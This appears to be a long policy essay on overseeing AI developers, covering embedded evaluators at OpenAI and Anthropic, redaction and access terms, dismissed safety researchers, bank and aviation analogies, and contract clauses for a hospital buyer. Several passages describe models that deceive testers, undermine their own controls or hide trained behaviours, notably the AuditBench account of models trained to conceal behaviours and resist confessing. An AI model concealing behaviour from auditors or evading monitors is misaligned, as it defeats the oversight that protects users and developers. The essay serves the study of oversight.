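| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, rewards, reasoning and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
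| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Other training runs fall outside the first phase | Under OpenAI's protocol on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves the evaluators and any further access | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
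| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The work serves mainly OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the collaboration progresses |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions, so METR's assignment covers a stage at which a model might learn that cheating is rewarded. METR can choose what to investigate within the run. Because the run is OpenAI's largest, OpenAI had less room to pick one that would make it look good. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

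Transluce is focusing on checking OpenAI's tests rather than searching for misconduct. If those tests miss deception, good results from them mean little. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect decisions to release models.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, may help OpenAI correct faults during training. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. A buyer who wants evidence for outsiders would learn more from an evaluator whose main product is a public report.

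### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Anthropic gave up that power over the METR team embedded at Anthropic. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, METR can say so publicly without revealing the redacted details.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

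Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this clause could cover most of the evidence. Anthropic's narrow redaction categories, fixed in advance, give a firm less room to remove something merely because it is embarrassing.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. Apollo argues that some of the gravest risks come from internal use, yet Transluce could not publish a finding that an unreleased model deceived its testers. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management can't withhold them from its overseers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and, in some cases, regulators receive unredacted reports.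 A buyer can write disclosure to both into the contract.

Apollo must also follow an attestation rule for what employees tell it. If an engineer says, for example, that OpenAI switched off a monitor for three days, Apollo may publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

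The rule protects OpenAI against an employee who is mistaken or knows only part of the story. But Apollo may be unable to find independent proof if the logs fall outside its agreed access. Asking for confirmation also tells OpenAI that somebody talked, and with a short list of approved employees, OpenAI may easily guess who. Employees have reason to worry about being identified after OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak.

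A buyer could keep the protection and reduce the risk by giving the firm a set period, perhaps ten business days, to confirm a statement or produce evidence against it. After that, the overseer could publish the statement as an employee's unconfirmed account. The overseer should also be able to withhold the employee's name and combine several questions in one request.

Publication may also have to wait for repairs, because a report on an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. The contract should limit this wait, for example to 45 days, so that a slow repair can't delay the report indefinitely.

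### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that. Transluce says the access in its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

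Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees say to each other when they aren't answering an evaluator's questions.

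According to Mother Jones, METR had set out a more demanding standard in October, saying that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find no deception in OpenAI's largest training run without learning whether managers had ignored a required review.

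OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord.

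The pilots may well satisfy the accord, which requires less than Altman promised. They also give outside testers access to evidence they seldom see, such as checkpoints and rewards from training. But employees are not normally limited to a few questions or a list of approved colleagues, so the critics are right that Altman's pledge remains unmet. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to meeting it.

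### Reasons for limits, and safeguards

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information from overseers. Details of training and computing power are commercially valuable, and some security information would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other fields already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

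Having the overseer work on site and on company equipment makes leaks less likely, but it may let the firm see which files the overseer opens. A manager who knows what the overseer is investigating could prepare an explanation or warn colleagues. The contract should therefore let the firm's security staff use file access logs to investigate leaks, but forbid them to share the logs with the teams being examined.

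Evaluators may also work for competitors, which is one reason Anthropic restricts access to its models' architecture. METR separates the embedded team from the rest of its staff, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosures of conflicts. OpenAI also screens Transluce's evaluators for security concerns, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest. A contract should allow a firm to reject evaluators only on such grounds and require it to give a written reason, because the firm could otherwise exclude a critic.

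Customers' data needs different protection because the firm may have promised to keep it private. The firm can share a random sample with names removed, or let the overseer submit a program that searches the data and returns only totals. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

AI summaries can be unreliable, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. If the overseer can't read the originals, the contract should let an independent person check a random sample of the summaries against them.

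An overseer has secrets of its own, such as its test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark. The computation itself took just over a minute. The report also quotes Google DeepMind staff about an arrangement that prevents Google from seeing the evaluator's prompts. Such methods work well for a fixed set of questions, but they don't help an overseer who needs to browse internal documents or ask an engineer what went wrong.

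### What a customer can demand

A hospital that only uses a model is unlikely to win a desk inside the developer's office. It may not even deal with the developer, because a software company can rent the model and sell the hospital a finished product. Its contract can still require:

- the name and version of the model, and of any software that filters or changes its answers
- written notice before any of these change
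- records of every summary, the patient record behind it and the version that produced it
- copies of outside reports on that version, including what the overseer could not examine
- an audit by a laboratory of the hospital's choice once a year, and after any incident that harms a patient
- prompt notice of serious faults that the supplier or another customer discovers.

The software company can promise the hospital only the information it can get from the developer. It therefore needs matching terms in its own contract with the developer, particularly on changes to the model. Otherwise, the developer could update the model without telling the company, and the company could not give the hospital the notice it is owed.

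The notice period should leave time for a test. If the laboratory needs 20 business days to run it, 30 business days' notice leaves ten for repairs and a decision. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the contract could allow it immediately if the supplier tells the hospital within a day and the laboratory runs a short test.

An overseer needs to know the exact version and setup because the same model can behave very differently in another setting. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other computer systems when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. An alarming report about an internal agent may therefore not apply to the hospital's product, and neither may a reassuring report about ChatGPT if the hospital has connected the model to its prescribing software, a combination nobody else has tested.

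Suppliers with many customers will resist individual audits. If 400 hospitals each sent a laboratory for five days a year, the supplier would host 2,000 days of visits. The hospitals could instead accept one thorough annual audit by a laboratory chosen by their association, and keep the right to individual visits after an incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. This could help public hospitals that have little bargaining power on their own.

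### Stating what the overseer could not examine

Every oversight arrangement leaves something out, and readers can't judge a report that finds no problems unless they know what was left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses separately whether Anthropic supplied adequate information for a claim, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR can therefore say that a claim may be true but that Anthropic has not shown it. METR also states that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public information out of its report.

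Apollo negotiated a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce plans to publish what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. But an overseer that hopes for another contract may choose not to use such a right, so the buyer should make disclosure a duty:

The overseer's report lists every claim the buyer asked the overseer to check. For each claim, the overseer states which models, records, staff and computing resources it requested, what it received and when, and what the overseen firm refused, delayed or redacted, along with the firm's reasons. The overseer also states whether the missing evidence could change its conclusion. If it could, the overseer marks the claim "not verified", and the firm may not describe the claim as verified. The firm may redact confidential details from these statements, but it may not conceal that evidence is missing.

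Under this clause, the hospital's laboratory might report that it tested the summarising system for 20 days but never received the version history. It would mark "the supplier tests every new version" as not verified, and the hospital could demand the history before renewing the contract.

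## Giving the overseer authority over safety practices

A laboratory that marks a supplier's claim "not verified" gives the hospital useful information, but it can't make the supplier hand over the missing history, repair a fault or postpone a release. The contract or the law must specify who has the authority to require these actions.

### Five powers

| Power | What a contract can grant | What only a statute can add | If the overseen firm refuses |
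|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Access to anything the firm controls | Access to a firm that never agreed to it | The overseer reports the refusal and the buyer can withhold payment; under a statute, an authority can fine the firm |
| Publish | A right to publish, with agreed redactions | A duty to publish, and protection if the firm sues | The overseer publishes what the contract allows; the firm may ask a court to stop it |
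| Report to a public authority | An exception to the confidentiality terms | A duty to report, and a duty on the authority to respond | The firm can't easily block a report it agreed to in advance, but it can choose another overseer next time |
| Require a correction | A deadline, with money at stake | An order that protects people outside the contract | The buyer stops paying, ends the contract or sues |
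| Stop training, release or use | A customer's right to stop its own use; a developer's promise to obey a stop | An order that binds every developer | Under a contract, the developer may go ahead and pay compensation; under a statute, it risks fines or a court order |

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The hospital can stop using the summarising system on its own wards, but it can't stop the developer from training the next model or selling the present one to other hospitals. A developer could agree to let its overseer stop training or sales, but it would still have a financial reason to break that agreement if the penalty were smaller than the gain. Suppose the developer would earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model on time, and would owe $5 million under its contract for overriding the overseer. It would be $25 million better off releasing the model and paying the penalty.

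The parties can make a stop harder to ignore by configuring the developer's release software to require the overseer's approval before publishing a new version. The developer's engineers could remove this control, but doing so would leave a record, and the contract could require the overseer to report the removal to the board. The overseer's powers should also continue after its dismissal, perhaps for six months, so that the developer can't escape a stop by ending the contract.

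### Silicon Valley Bank

Advocates of stronger powers for overseers often argue that information achieves little without authority. Bank supervision is a good test of this claim, because bank supervisors see far more of a bank than most AI evaluators see of a developer.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with 31 findings from its supervisors still open. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own supervision. SVB had invested its customers' deposits largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

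A finding is a written notice of what a bank must correct. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed. According to the dates in the Federal Reserve's list, 15 of them had been open for more than a year, and five of those 15 were labeled "matter requiring immediate attention".

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money; considered a poor rating for governance but decided they lacked the evidence |
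| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | Began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that would commit the bank to repairs |
| August 2022 | Gave SVB its first ratings as a large bank, after a six-month postponement, and rated its governance less than satisfactory |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

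The Federal Reserve had the authority to order SVB to fix its problems. But the examiners who knew the bank best worked in San Francisco, and Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington had to approve an enforcement action against a bank of that size. In practice, the examiners also sought the Board staff's agreement before changing a rating. In 2021 the examiners told SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

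The examiners also had no clear point at which they had to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the rules for moving from a finding to an enforcement action. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the rules required examiners to consider how many findings were open but set no threshold. Federal Reserve officials replied that specific criteria would leave examiners less room to deal with new kinds of risk. One law does force supervisors to take increasingly severe steps, but mainly when a bank's capital runs low. SVB had the top rating for capital, so a trigger based on capital didn't help.

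Two reviews disagree about why the supervisors were so slow. The 2023 review partly blamed a change of policy after 2018, which staff felt had raised the burden of proof for criticising a bank. The second review, by the consulting firm Starling, instead blamed a culture of risk aversion in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced Starling's preliminary findings in September 2026 but did not release the full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the second review of trying to "rewrite history". Both reviews found that supervisors acted too slowly and that it was unclear who could decide.

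Faster action on the findings might not have saved SVB. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 addressed the bank's core financial risks. The Federal Reserve's list includes the six findings on liquidity and one on how the bank modelled interest rates, so this is hard to accept at face value. Bowman may have meant that these findings concerned how SVB measured and planned for its risks, not how large the risks were. If so, SVB could have corrected every one and still held too many long-term securities.

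The case therefore shows only that information was of little use when the people who had it couldn't act alone and nobody had a deadline to decide, which is a narrower claim than the one it is often used to support. It is also a single case, and people study it because the bank failed. Similar banks had about ten open findings each and survived, so an unresolved finding is weak evidence of a coming disaster.

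Delay is probably a worse problem with AI developers. Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and SVB's failure, and a developer may release several models in that time. SVB's supervisors could see its losses in its accounts, but an evaluator who suspects that a model is deceptive may never have such clear evidence, which gives everyone a better excuse to wait. An evaluator working under a contract also lacks the legal powers that the Federal Reserve had but was slow to use.

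### An escalation clause

In August 2023, after SVB failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises other American banks, began requiring its examiners to consider enforcement when a bank leaves a serious finding uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who thinks enforcement is unnecessary must justify that in writing. GAO noted that the rule sets no deadline.

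The hospital can borrow this idea and add the missing deadlines:

> The laboratory grades each confirmed fault as critical, serious or minor, and sends the finding within one business day to the supplier's head of safety, named in Schedule B. A fault is critical if it could kill or seriously injure a patient. The laboratory tells the hospital of a critical finding at the same time as the supplier, and the hospital suspends the affected function as soon as it learns of the finding. Only the hospital's medical director may end the suspension before the laboratory has confirmed the repair, and must record why. The head of safety accepts or rejects each finding in writing within 2 business days if it is critical, 10 if it is serious and 30 if it is minor. An acceptance gives a repair date, and a rejection gives its reasons and evidence. If the head of safety does not reply in time, the supplier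 has accepted the finding and must repair the fault within a further 10 business days. If the head of safety rejects a critical or serious finding, or the supplier misses a repair date, the laboratory sends the finding and any reply to the supplier's board and the medical director within one business day. The board gives a written decision within 5 business days. Three serious findings open for more than 30 business days count together as a critical finding. If the laboratory decides not to escalate a finding that qualifies, it records its reasons.

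The supplier's board decides any disputed critical finding within nine business days of the laboratory confirming the fault. The rule about three serious findings addresses the problem at SVB, where findings kept accumulating without triggering any action. The parties should set a specific number, though three is arbitrary and they could choose another.

The clause gives the supplier a reason to dispute grades, because the consequences of a fault depend on whether it is graded critical. The laboratory should therefore set the grade, and the supplier should be able to contest it only after the suspension has begun. Lawyers may also advise the head of safety to keep written rejections vague, since a patient's lawyer could use a detailed one in court. Requiring evidence as well as reasons makes vagueness easier to spot, but it cannot guarantee a candid answer, however the clause is worded.

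A deadline works only if the duty it applies to is enforceable. GAO (2024) reported that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards on corporate governance and risk management, which may have contributed to its delays with SVB. A laboratory that criticises the supplier's "safety culture" would have the same difficulty if the contract contained no safety culture obligation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

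Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a failed sensor set off MCAS, flight control software that Boeing had added to the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but it had delegated part of the checking to "authorized representatives". AirInsight explains that these were Boeing employees whom the FAA allowed to confirm on its behalf that designs met its requirements.

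The arrangement gave authority to people who knew the aircraft well and didn't need to ask Boeing for access. But Boeing employed them, and a House committee found several cases in which they failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, nobody passed those concerns to the FAA, and they did not lead to adequate design changes.

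Boeing broke no rule by keeping some safety findings to itself. A test pilot judged one condition "catastrophic", and six internal Boeing reports recorded that judgment over several years. CBS News reports that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers, and that the FAA did not require it to. The transport department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

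The committee found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Moving every representative onto the FAA's payroll would therefore have removed the pressure of working for Boeing, but FAA managers could still have overruled them at Boeing's request.

No government has yet given an AI developer's employees comparable authority to approve its models. The nearest equivalent is a developer's own safety team, whose risk reports outsiders may rely on when they have no access of their own. Embedded evaluators differ because they work for another organisation. If Anthropic dislikes a report by the METR staff embedded there, they can lose their access but not their jobs. Accenture's staff fall between METR's and a developer's own employees in how closely they resemble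 Boeing's, because Anthropic pays for their work. All of them work beside the people they assess, though, and may come to see problems in the same way.

An unsafe AI model can also be harder to withdraw than an unsafe aircraft. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the parameters and others have copied them.

The "catastrophic" result stayed inside Boeing. A contract can guard against this by making the overseer's staff report anything that could change a conclusion about safety, even if no test or rule requires it. The report should go to the overseer's own head office and to the buyer, so that no manager at the overseen firm can withhold it.

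### The dismissals at OpenAI

An overseer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to such contacts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Both deny sharing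 company secrets.

In Wang's case, by contrast, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

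OpenAI says all three safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but did not describe the breach.

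The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a press report about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired for the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not its only reason. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible.

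Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right, since a company may have good grounds for dismissing someone and good legal reasons not to publish them. But the effect on other employees is the same either way. According to CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outside evaluators.

### What a protected channel would need to say

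The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The letter is quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Much of the dispute concerns points that a written rule could have settled in advance: which app people could use, what they could discuss and who had approved it. A protected channel would need to cover at least the following:

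- **Who may use it.** Any employee or contractor may contact the overseer without asking a manager first.
- **What they may say.** They may share anything relevant to the claims under review, except for a short written list of secrets, such as the details of a model's architecture. A named person answers questions about borderline cases within two business days.
- **Which medium they use.** The overseer runs the channel and keeps the messages for a fixed period. Nobody needs a personal phone, and the firm may not search the channel.
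- **What the firm may punish.** Leaks to the press or to competitors stay outside the protection, as does sharing a listed secret on purpose.
- **How the firm must proceed.** Before it dismisses anyone who used the channel in the past 12 months, it gives written reasons to that person and the evidence to an independent reviewer, who decides within 20 business days whether the contact with the overseer was a reason.

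The reviewer could examine confidential evidence that the firm would not publish, which would answer OpenAI's objection to arguing about employment in public. A firm that suspects a leak can't wait 20 days, so it should be able to cut off an employee's access to secrets immediately while still paying the employee.

If the overseer keeps employees' messages, a court might later order it to hand them over. Some employees would speak only if no record existed. The overseer could reduce the risk to them by storing their names separately from what they said, but it should tell them plainly that it can't promise complete secrecy.

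A contract between a developer and its overseer may give the developer's employees no rights of their own. The developer's employment contracts should therefore also protect employees who raise concerns with the overseer, so that a dismissed employee could rely on that protection. Buyers should not assume that whistleblower laws protect these employees, since a law that covers reports to a public authority may not cover a message to a private evaluator.

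### Should a private overseer give orders?

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator would set requirements for its clients and could collect fines if the government allowed it. Supporters of binding powers can point to the speed of AI development. The people who find a fault understand it best and could order a repair the same day, while an official who must first learn the technology may take months. Developers can also ignore advice more easily than orders.

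One objection is that an overseer who directs safety practices will later judge its own instructions. Suppose the hospital's laboratory orders the developer to install a filter that catches omitted allergies. If the next test showed that the filter doesn't work, the laboratory would have to report its own mistake, so it may choose to test something else. The developer can also defend itself by saying that it followed the laboratory's order.

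SVB's supervision offers some evidence of this. The Federal Reserve Board staff who helped decide the bank's ratings also graded how well the San Francisco office supervised its banks. In 2022, as SVB's condition worsened, they rated that office's supervision of large banks "Strong". The Federal Reserve's review acknowledged a potential conflict in this arrangement, though its main concern was that San Francisco's staff would defer to the people who graded them.

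The overseer can avoid much of the problem by requiring results instead of methods. If the laboratory requires only that omissions fall below 1 in 10,000 before release, the developer chooses the repair and the laboratory has no method of its own to defend. Bank supervisors similarly assess a bank's managers but do not run the bank. This approach is harder to follow when nobody can measure the result. For example, an evaluator who finds that a developer could not detect a deceptive model may have little to demand except a specific kind of monitoring.

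The other objection is about accountability, and ordering results doesn't resolve it. Stopping a large training run can cost a developer many millions of dollars and deprive its customers of something useful. When a government agency does this, the developer can usually appeal to a court, and voters can replace the politicians responsible. A private organisation answers to its owners or donors, and perhaps to the clients it is supposed to restrain.

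Hadfield and Clark would hold private regulators accountable through a licence that the government could revoke. Revoking it punishes a regulator for its overall record, but doesn't let a developer challenge a mistaken order or let the public challenge a failure to issue one. A scheme that gives private regulators binding powers would therefore need to allow both kinds of appeal to a public body, which would then have to understand individual cases anyway.

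### The overseer finds, a public body orders

The obvious compromise is to let the overseer investigate and recommend, while an agency issues any orders. This lets the overseer stay out of decisions it will later have to assess, and the developer faces an authority that must follow legal procedures. The European Commission's power to appoint experts under the AI Act has roughly this form. California's signed laws lack the first part of this arrangement because they don't require overseers to send their findings to the state.

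Enforcement can be delayed when examiners find problems but other officials must approve the orders, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. An AI agency with few technical staff would probably be even slower. If a training run has 30 days left and the agency needs 60 to decide, the order will arrive 30 days after the run ends.

A statute could let a licensed overseer halt a release or a training run for up to ten days while the agency decides whether to confirm, change or lift the stop. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $2 million and the harm in question would cost $1 billion. A full ten-day stop then costs $20 million, and is worth it if it reduces the chance of that harm by more than 2 percentage points. An overseer that bears neither cost may judge this badly, stopping too much to protect its reputation or too little to protect its next contract. The agency should therefore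 publish its decision on every stop and be able to impose one on its own.

The statute must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the stop lapses, officials who think it safer to do nothing will let developers proceed by default, as SVB's supervisors in effect did with the bank. But a private organisation can halt a company until the agency acts if the stop continues. The better default depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A stop on publishing a model's parameters should continue until the agency decides, because publication is permanent, while a stop on adding a feature to a hosted product could lapse, because the developer can switch the feature off later.

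Bowman's questions about bank supervision apply to any such agency: "who owns the decision to move forward? Who has authority to act?" Legislators can answer them in a statute by naming an office and giving it a deadline. A buyer who can't wait for a statute can answer them in its contract. Under the hospital's clause, the laboratory reports a critical fault and the medical director decides whether doctors may keep using the system.

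## Checking that the overseer is reliable

Doctors stop using part of the summarising system when the hospital's laboratory reports a critical fault, and carry on if it reports nothing. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the laboratory reports critical faults that don't exist and how often it misses real ones, and it can't learn either from the laboratory's reports.

### Missed faults and false alarms

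An overseer can miss a fault, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that doesn't exist. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, of which 200 have a serious fault. It detects 60 per cent of the faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the sound systems.

| | Laboratory reports a fault | Laboratory gives a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault present | 120 | 80 missed faults |
| No serious fault | 80 false alarms | 720 |

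Of the 800 clean reports, 80 (10 per cent) are wrong, as are 80 of the 200 reports of a fault (40 per cent). A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a system is faulty from 20 to 10 per cent.

The buyer can work out how often clean reports are wrong only if it knows the detection rate. At 90 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent of clean reports would be wrong (20 of 740). At 10 per cent, the laboratory would report faults as often in sound systems as in faulty ones. A fifth of its clean reports would be wrong (180 of 900), the same as the share of faulty systems among all those tested, so a clean report would give the buyer no evidence that a system is sound.

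If d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

odds of a fault after a clean report = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

In the table, the odds before the test are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 0.4 ÷ 0.9 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10 per cent. The buyer needs both rates, because a laboratory that rejected nine systems in ten at random would have a detection rate of 90 per cent, but its results would give the buyer no information.

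### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant faults and count how many the laboratory reports. For example, an engineer could alter a copy of the hospital's system so that it drops allergies recorded in scanned letters or under a drug's old brand name. The laboratory must not know what the faults are, and the altered copy must never reach the wards.

If the laboratory's true detection rate were exactly 90 per cent, it would find all of n independent faults with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2 per cent for 28 faults and 4.7 per cent for 29. Finding 29 out of 29 therefore supports a detection rate above 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the laboratory misses one, the relevant probability is that of missing one or none:

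0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

To be 95 per cent confident that the overseer detects at least 90 per cent of faults, the buyer needs to test it on 46 faults if it allows one miss, or 61 if it allows two. By the same method, detecting 16 out of 20 faults, as in the hospital's original contract, supports a detection rate of only about 60 per cent.

Engineers use this test on people who inspect metal for cracks. NASA's point estimate method requires 29 flawed specimens, and the engineering reference site AFGROW reports that NASA has used tests with cracks of a single size to qualify suppliers' inspections.

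Even a good laboratory will often fail this test. One that detects 95 per cent of faults has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29, so a failure leaves its reliability unproven, but the buyer should not take it as proof of incompetence. The test is also expensive, adding $87,000 to the $200,000 for the laboratory's work if each fault costs $3,000 to design and verify. The buyer should include some unaltered copies to measure false alarms. No alarms on 29 sound copies would support a false alarm rate below 10 per cent, although someone would have to check that any alarm was really false.

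A detection rate also applies only to the conditions of the test, including who did the testing and how long they had. NASA's tests assess a method and a specific inspector together, so a laboratory that passes with its best tester has not shown what its trainees can do. Similarly, a score from a 20-day test is little evidence of what an evaluator would find in four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told WFAE that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

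### Why planted faults may be easier to find

People who plant faults to test an overseer can only plant faults that someone has thought of. They also have to confirm that each one makes the system fail, which favours faults that a test can trigger. A real fault may be one that nobody has imagined, and it may appear only when three rare circumstances coincide.

Adding more easy faults to the test doesn't help measure reliability. AFGROW explains that cracks an inspector is almost certain to find reveal very little about the inspector's ability, however many the test includes. The most informative cracks are those the inspector might or might not find. The US Air Force prefers to estimate how the chance of detection changes with crack size, rather than test a single size. An AI buyer could similarly grade its seeded faults by difficulty and report a detection rate for each grade. It could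 also put back real faults that the developer has fixed, provided the laboratory being tested has never seen them.

An experiment on AI auditors shows how much their results depend on the way the hidden behaviour is planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and tried to identify its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated every investigation 16 times with each set of tools.

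| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best extra tool, which tried many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that adjusted the model's internal workings towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, it brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared when the models had also been trained not to confess by the stronger of two methods. A laboratory's score could therefore be high or low depending on how the buyer created the faults.

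Access to a model's internal workings did not guarantee better results either. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into the right hypothesis. A buyer should therefore test the whole overseer, including the people or agents who interpret the evidence, rather than judge it by its list of tools.

These rates probably overstate the agent's performance. It could name ten possible behaviours, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right, so nine false alarms did not lower its score. A hospital that received ten alleged faults, one of them real, would have to pay someone to investigate all ten. But Haiku is the small model in Anthropic's range, and a stronger one might find more.

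### Back-checking a share of the work

A buyer can also have someone else repeat part of the laboratory's work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did this for a fifth of the auditors' pollution readings. The buyer chooses that part at random after the laboratory has reported, so the laboratory can't take more care over the work that will be checked.

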